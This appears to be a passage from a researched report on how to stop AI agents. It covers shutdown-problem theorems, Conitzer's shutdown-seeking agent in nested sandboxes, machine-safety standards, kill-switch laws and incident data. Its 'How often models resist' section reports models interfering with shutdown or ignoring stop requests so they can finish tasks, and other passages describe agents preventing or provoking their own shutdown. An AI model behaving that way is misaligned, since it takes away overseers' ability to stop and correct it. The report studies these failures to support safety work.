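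Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents in this position. In his model, the agent shuts down immediately when the button is pressed, so he assumes everything a forced kill provides. The agent can only influence the probability of a press. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it.

Suppose an agent rates staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and that the probability of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 20% if it interferes with the button and 90% if it invites the press. Interfering has the highest expected value, at 8.8, compared with 7 for doing nothing and 4.6 for inviting the press. Thornley's first theorem generalises this to agents that don't calculate with numbers. If an agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press, and if it prefers what happens when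 the button is pressed, it will try to cause the press. Most of the theorem's conditions are mild, such as that the agent has consistent preferences and thinks at least one step ahead. The condition most open to dispute is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

The first theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack one. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long one. Since it prefers four facts to three in a short run, it must prefer four in a short run to two in a long one. By the same reasoning, each short run can tie with at most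 one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. This assumes that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes, a condition called completeness.

An agent may interfere with the button even when doing so requires a large sacrifice. The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, and long tasks need patient agents.

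Developers could also train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doesn't think this can give real assurance. There are many ways to influence whether the button is pressed, and an agent that avoids all those it met in training may have learned only a list of forbidden acts. Even a general aversion could be too weak when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity. He argues that developers don't understand these systems well enough to tell whether the aversion is general and strong enough.

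### The dog that drops it when asked

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies with an example about his dog. Left to itself, the dog prefers to eat the revolting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so it may change which outcome the agent expects to be better. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between interfering with the button after a request and leaving it alone, and that distinction violates the disputed condition.

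Thorstad asks whether the theorems support fears of an existential catastrophe, and his reply is persuasive on that question. An agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is much less extreme than one that ignores an emphatic warning of disaster. The reply is weaker for everyday stops. A request to stop paying invoices is only mild evidence of harm, and an agent can make the request less likely before anyone has made it. To rule that out, the agent must also respect the wishes people would have if they knew what it was doing.

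Thornley has been exploring agents that violate completeness by having no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who trained such agents in small grid games where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded the agents for making each possible length equally likely and for collecting as many coins as possible within each length, and they became nearly perfect at both.

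Thorstad objects to how much such an agent gives up. If a longer game offers a hundred times as many coins, the agent still chooses the short game half the time, and it loses more as the longer game offers more. A company would likewise object to an agent that was as likely to let its access expire as to renew it when the work required a renewal. But the operator may prefer to decide whether the agent keeps running anyway, and the loss is then much smaller.

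### A stop that outranks every task

Benavoli and colleagues show why a simpler approach, an ordinary penalty for disobedience, isn't enough. Suppose a designer scores an agent by the total value of its work, minus 1,000 if it evades a stop. The agent will obey if the remaining work is worth 900, but not if it is worth 1,100. A larger penalty raises this threshold, but no finite penalty prevents evasion for every possible task.

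Their solution is to rank outcomes the way a dictionary ranks words. The agent first compares whether each action obeys the stop, and considers the value of the work only if the actions tie. It would therefore rather obey and earn nothing than evade the stop and earn a million. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because no amount of the lesser good can outweigh the greater. The agent must put being switched off first only after somebody has told it to stop. Otherwise, it would shut down at once and never do any work.

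Benavoli and colleagues concede that an agent would find such a rule hard to learn from preference data, because any finite set of human choices fits a very large penalty as well as an infinite one. A strict ranking also has an odd effect under uncertainty, since the agent should put any amount of effort into making a missed stop slightly less likely before it pays a single invoice. Perez notes that Benavoli and colleagues also require surrounding infrastructure that can bring the system to a safe state. If the invoice agent obeys a stop between its two calls, something else has to complete the books.

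The rule has a gap in the same place as the kill switch. Whether the agent obeys a stop order or never receives one, it disobeys nobody. The two outcomes therefore tie on obedience, and the value of the work decides between them. Unless the ranking also covers interference with the order, the agent does better if nobody gives the order.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes an agent whose main goal is to be shut down and whose second goal is to do useful work for as long as it can't achieve the first. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosures that limit what software can reach. A simple button between the inner and outer sandboxes shuts the agent down. The designers deliberately make the inner sandbox weak, so that an agent with any ability they would consider dangerous can also get out and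 switch itself off. An agent without such an ability can't reach the button, so it keeps working.

Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who follow this scheme never create a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at some level in between before they build a dangerous one.
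- That system leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption is the least secure. Conitzer acknowledges that a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the product works. Perez says that no engineer can provide the guarantee. The first assumption is also demanding, because designers would have to foresee every dangerous ability and build a way out for each.

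People usually want a stoppable agent not to seek the stop, and the scheme also gives that up. If the invoice agent's main goal were to be switched off and it noticed that its operator kills agents that pay the wrong supplier, it could pay the wrong supplier to get itself killed. Conitzer tries to prevent such behaviour by making the button easier to reach than any other form of shutdown. He also worries that an agent might make large changes in the world to ensure that it stays off. If the button works as intended, though, this is the only one of these proposals in which a more capable agent is easier to stop.

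### How often models resist

In experiments where a shutdown would stop a model from finishing its task, some leading models of 2025 interfered with the shutdown in most runs. Perez reports a much lower rate, 15.8%, from a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios by Chen and colleagues. Resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour in that benchmark.

Biyani and colleagues also tested the seven newer models on stop requests in recorded conversations between software developers and a coding agent. The models failed to comply with 1.4% of these requests, and four of the seven complied every time. Doubts about who sent the request explain only some of the failures, because 61% of them came after the model had checked the operator's signature and found it valid. In about a quarter of the failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. On one set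 of programming tasks, more than half the failures came with no stated reason. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the pattern fits the planning argument, in which an agent resists a stop for the sake of its task.

A forced kill would have ended every one of those runs. But the test begins when the request arrives, so it can't detect an agent that has already kept its operator from making one.

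## What do machine-safety standards and AI rules ask of a stop?

Engineers who build physical machines face the same choice. They can have a machine's own controls bring it to rest, or cut its power and let it come to rest without further control. International standards define both kinds of stop and set conditions for using them in an emergency.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in when power to the motors and other moving parts goes off. The closest things an agent has to a power supply are its running process and its bank credential, because it needs both to pay anyone.

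| Category | What happens to the machine | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | SIGKILL, at any point in an invoice |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | The harness finishes the current invoice, runs line 10 and exits, and the operator revokes the bank credential |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest, and the power stays on | The harness finishes the current invoice and waits, still able to pay |

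Only categories 0 and 1 may serve as an emergency stop. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, for example when a motor has to hold a part in position, but a machine that still has power can start moving again because of a fault or a stray command. Similarly, a paused agent goes back to paying invoices if a bug clears its flag. (Freezing the agent with SIGSTOP resembles category 2, but nothing brings the current invoice to a good stopping point first.)

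A category 0 stop can take longer than a category 1 stop. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after the power goes off, whereas its motor could have braked it in seconds. Designers therefore choose between them by assessing the risks of the particular machine. An agent that has started jobs on other machines presents a somewhat similar problem. SIGKILL ends the harness immediately, but the jobs keep running, and a harness with a few seconds to cancel them might have ended the whole activity sooner.

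A category 1 stop relies on controls that may be faulty, so engineers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has come to rest. Sending SIGKILL after a grace period works the same way.

A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop itself. Perez quotes its rules that a "single human action" must be enough to trigger the stop and that the stop "shall override all other functions". The second rule matters for code that shields a payment and its entry in the books from cancellation. If the shield has a time limit, finishing both is the controlled part of a category 1 stop. Without a limit, the agent could wait forever for the bank to answer, and the payment function would then override the stop.

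ISO 13850 also requires the stop to stay in force until a person resets it, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. A supervisor that restarts a killed agent a tenth of a second later would break that rule. Under the standard, an emergency stop supplements guards and other protection and never replaces them. Both standards cover machinery, so they don't bind the maker of an invoice agent, but they are the most thorough answer engineers have given to the question of how a stop should work.

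### When the stop itself does the damage

For ordinary halts, some escalators use a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest over about a metre and a half so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency button stops the steps at once, and Perez points out that pressing it needlessly can injure the people it is meant to protect. That risk is worth taking when someone's clothing is caught in the steps, but not when the station is closing for the night.

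In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can be worse than no stop, because refineries and reactors hold material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. If someone cuts the power or closes a valve without accounting for this, the reaction may run out of control or the plant may release the gas that the shutdown was supposed to contain. Designers therefore fix the order of the shutdown steps in advance. Under American law, even when a federal court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner" may stay.

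The invoice agent is more like the escalator. If it is killed between its two calls, the next run can repair the damage, provided the developer has planned for that. But it would be more like the plant if it had to keep running to prevent harm. Suppose it schedules payments for the next morning and cancels any that fail an overnight fraud check. Killing it in the evening would let the fraudulent payments go out.

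A stopped machine can still be unsafe, as a railway accident in Quebec showed. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Canada and the United States responded with rules for securing a train after it has stopped. The equivalent precaution for an agent is to check whether anything it leaves behind, such as a lock, a scheduled job or a payment on hold, is harmless only while the agent runs.

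### A separate system for shutting down

A process plant usually has two control systems. The ordinary one keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. The other, called a safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, logic and shutdown valves, and brings the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold.

The main reason for keeping them apart is that a failure of the ordinary controls is one of the things that make a shutdown necessary. If a controller freezes with the heating valve open, a shutdown routine in the same controller freezes with it. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Say the ordinary controls fail dangerously once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in a hundred:

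| How often a control failure also disables the shutdown system | Time between accidents, on average |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 years |
| One time in ten, through a shared part | 92 years |
| Every time | 10 years |

Even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit of separation. The stop flag at line 3 overlaps almost completely with the payments because they run in the same process, usually in the same thread. Separation also keeps the shutdown system small. Engineers often change the ordinary controls, and each change could break a shutdown routine that shares their code.

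The plant's shutdown system is outside the ordinary controls, but it can still close the valves in the order that the designers worked out. Stopping an agent from outside has so far meant losing the cleanup, because the cleanup was part of the harness. As in the plant, a small separate program could handle an orderly stop. With its own access to the bank and the books, it could block new payments, kill the harness, check with the bank which payments went through and then correct the books. That program would need its own testing, and it could do harm if somebody took it over.

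Plant engineers also usually design plants so that losing power or signal moves them towards their safe state. A cut cable then causes a shutdown rather than preventing one. Perez notes that this is common practice but that the relevant standard doesn't require it. A bank credential that expires unless somebody renews it follows the same principle.

Separate safety systems can still fail. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Its creators had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. In 2014 four workers died at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, after control room staff attributed several high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensed water. A stop that waits for a person to recognise the danger depends on that person interpreting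 the evidence correctly.

### Where the AI rules place the stop

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act covers stopping high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An agent that only pays its owner's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

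In machine-safety terms, the wording fits a category 1 or category 2 stop better than an immediate power cut, because cutting power doesn't by itself put anything in a safe state. The Act doesn't specify whether the button belongs in the system's own code. Under a recital, which guides interpretation, the system should have "in-built operational constraints" that it can't override. A flag in the harness would meet that description if the model can't reset it, and so would a switch outside the harness.

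Perez criticises the provision for leaving difficult questions unanswered. The Act does not define a safe state, and whether an agent has reached one depends on which of its parts have stopped and what was preserved in the process. The company that supplies the system must build the stop, and the company that uses it must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities may not operate the stop themselves, but they can order a system off the market.

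The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer to specifying where the stop should be. It is non-binding guidance with more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to build shutdown mechanisms "outside the agent's reasoning loop as system-level privileges" and to prevent the agent from tampering with them.

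"Reasoning loop" could mean the model's own deliberation or the whole agent loop. In the first case, a flag at line 3 is already outside it. "System-level privileges" suggests something stronger, like the operating system's power to kill a process. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance that is just as mixed. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in a case study of OpenClaw, recommends running the kill switch separately from the agent, for example in the infrastructure or in the orchestration layer. In many products, the orchestration layer is the harness. Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS operating system is clearer, because it forbids agents to disable the functions that terminate a process. All these texts call for a stop beyond the model's reach, but only some clearly call for one beyond the harness's reach too.

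The report also calls for more than one strength of stop. One of its examples is IBM's "containment ladder", which first limits how often the agent may call its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and finally uses a kill switch that allows no recovery. Google Cloud suggests bundling an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The invoice agent's two calls are an obvious bundle, though the company can reverse only the entry in its books without outside help. According to the report, whoever controls the agent's environment is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

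Guidance from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends automatic emergency shutdowns when an agent crosses a set threshold, with a manual shutdown as the last resort. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* objects that this treats the agent as a single thing. An agent may have handed tasks to other agents and given them passwords, and "killing the parent does not recall the children". The objection is sound, and the article proposes controls that record the agent's state when it stops, undo changes and contain messages between agents. The article is less convincing when it faults Berkeley for not explaining how a shutdown mechanism survives an agent that works around it. That is a problem for switches the agent can reach, but a process can't work around SIGKILL once somebody has sent it.

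Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding requirement to stop, or to be able to stop, in only seven. Only three of those apply to a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency may ask for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. None of the forty covers the servers on which a harness runs, the chips or the power supply, and none specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts.

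### Kill switches in Congress and California

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require companies that develop and run the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

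The bill covers few companies because it applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that offers such a system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day, or ten times that if a company ignored an emergency order.

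If the department ordered the provider of the invoice agent's model to stop, the agent would get no more replies at line 5. The harness would still carry out the tool calls in the last reply it had received, which in the earlier example could send another €9,000. Blocking those calls would require a second stop at the harness or the bank, but the bill isn't addressed to either. The bill requires the provider to preserve the model and its operating data when it stops. The provider could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. As Perez notes, the bill doesn't limit how long an order lasts or set conditions for lifting it.

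Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

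California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that, according to its title, is meant to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues still listed the order among proposals in mid-November, together with Lieu's bill, a second House bill and one in the Senate. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a state bill, S.B. 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model, its training and every version of it they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

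Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official with the power to order a stop must still find out: where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. In July, Hugging Face could not have identified where its incident came from.

### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of incidents comes from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately code the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved disagreements between the models using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set,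 and decided the hardest cases himself.

AI was incidental in 187 incidents. Of the remaining 1,213, 241 involved a stop and 972 did not. Only 32 of the stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies, agencies, courts and service providers decided on the rest. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, which Perez does not count as a stop.

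A stop was possible but absent in 632 of the 972 cases. What was missing depended strongly on how independently the system acted:

| Kind of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

The last row rests on only 30 cases, most of them unlike an invoice agent, so it is a weaker argument for building better switches into agents than it seems. Fifteen of the cases involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents.

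Of the 120 agentic incidents, 38 ended in a stop and another 35 are in the table. That leaves 47 in which a stop was available and nobody used it. On these figures, unused switches were a bigger problem for agentic systems than missing ones. But 47 may be too high, because the two models disagreed most over whether a stop was "available but unused" or "possible but absent", and Perez's rules put many doubtful cases in the first group.

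The study has other weaknesses. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The database is also made up of things that went wrong, so a switch that prevented harm would rarely appear in it. The finding that 80% of these publicly recorded AI harms ran their course therefore doesn't mean that stops fail four times out of five.

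### Who may press the switch, and what a mistake costs

Bystanders don't always stop an escalator in an emergency, even though anyone may do so. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority had once feared pranks and did not advertise its stop buttons until an escalator strangled a rider there too.

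Where a stop is dangerous or disruptive, fewer people are allowed to order it. American rules for chemical plants assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. After a refinery fire in 2012, California added a refinery rule that lets any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could divide authority the same way for an AI agent if stopping it suddenly would do harm.

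British trains vary the effect of the alarm instead. If a passenger pulls it at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is much like letting an agent finish its invoice. Perez illustrates the drawback with a 2013 incident on the London Underground, when smoke filled a carriage near Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but nobody told them so, and after seeing no response, about thirteen of them climbed down onto the track. Someone who presses "stop" and then sees one more payment go through may likewise kill the agent between its two calls. The agent should confirm at once that it has received the stop and say what it is finishing.

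How freely a company can hand out the right to stop depends on what a needless stop costs. If the agent is faulty with probability *p*, a missed stop costs *H* and every stop costs *C*, then stopping is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose €9,000 is at stake in each further pass through the loop. A controlled stop between invoices costs €50 in delay, while a kill costs €400 because somebody has to check with the bank. The controlled stop is then worth using if the chance that something is wrong is above about 0.6%, while the kill is worth using only above about 4%. Better cleanup therefore saves the accounts office some trouble and also lets people stop the agent on weaker evidence.

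A mistaken stop ordered by a government can do far more harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and the department issued another with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez wants emergency orders against AI systems to give reasons, name the activity they stop, expire soon unless renewed, and be open to prompt review.

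He also wants each order to state the conditions for restarting the system, which no AI rule in his survey does. Aviation has such a practice. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes, it set no date for the model's return, and each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had made the required corrections. Similarly, whoever restarts the invoice agent should first know why somebody stopped it and whether the last supplier has been paid.
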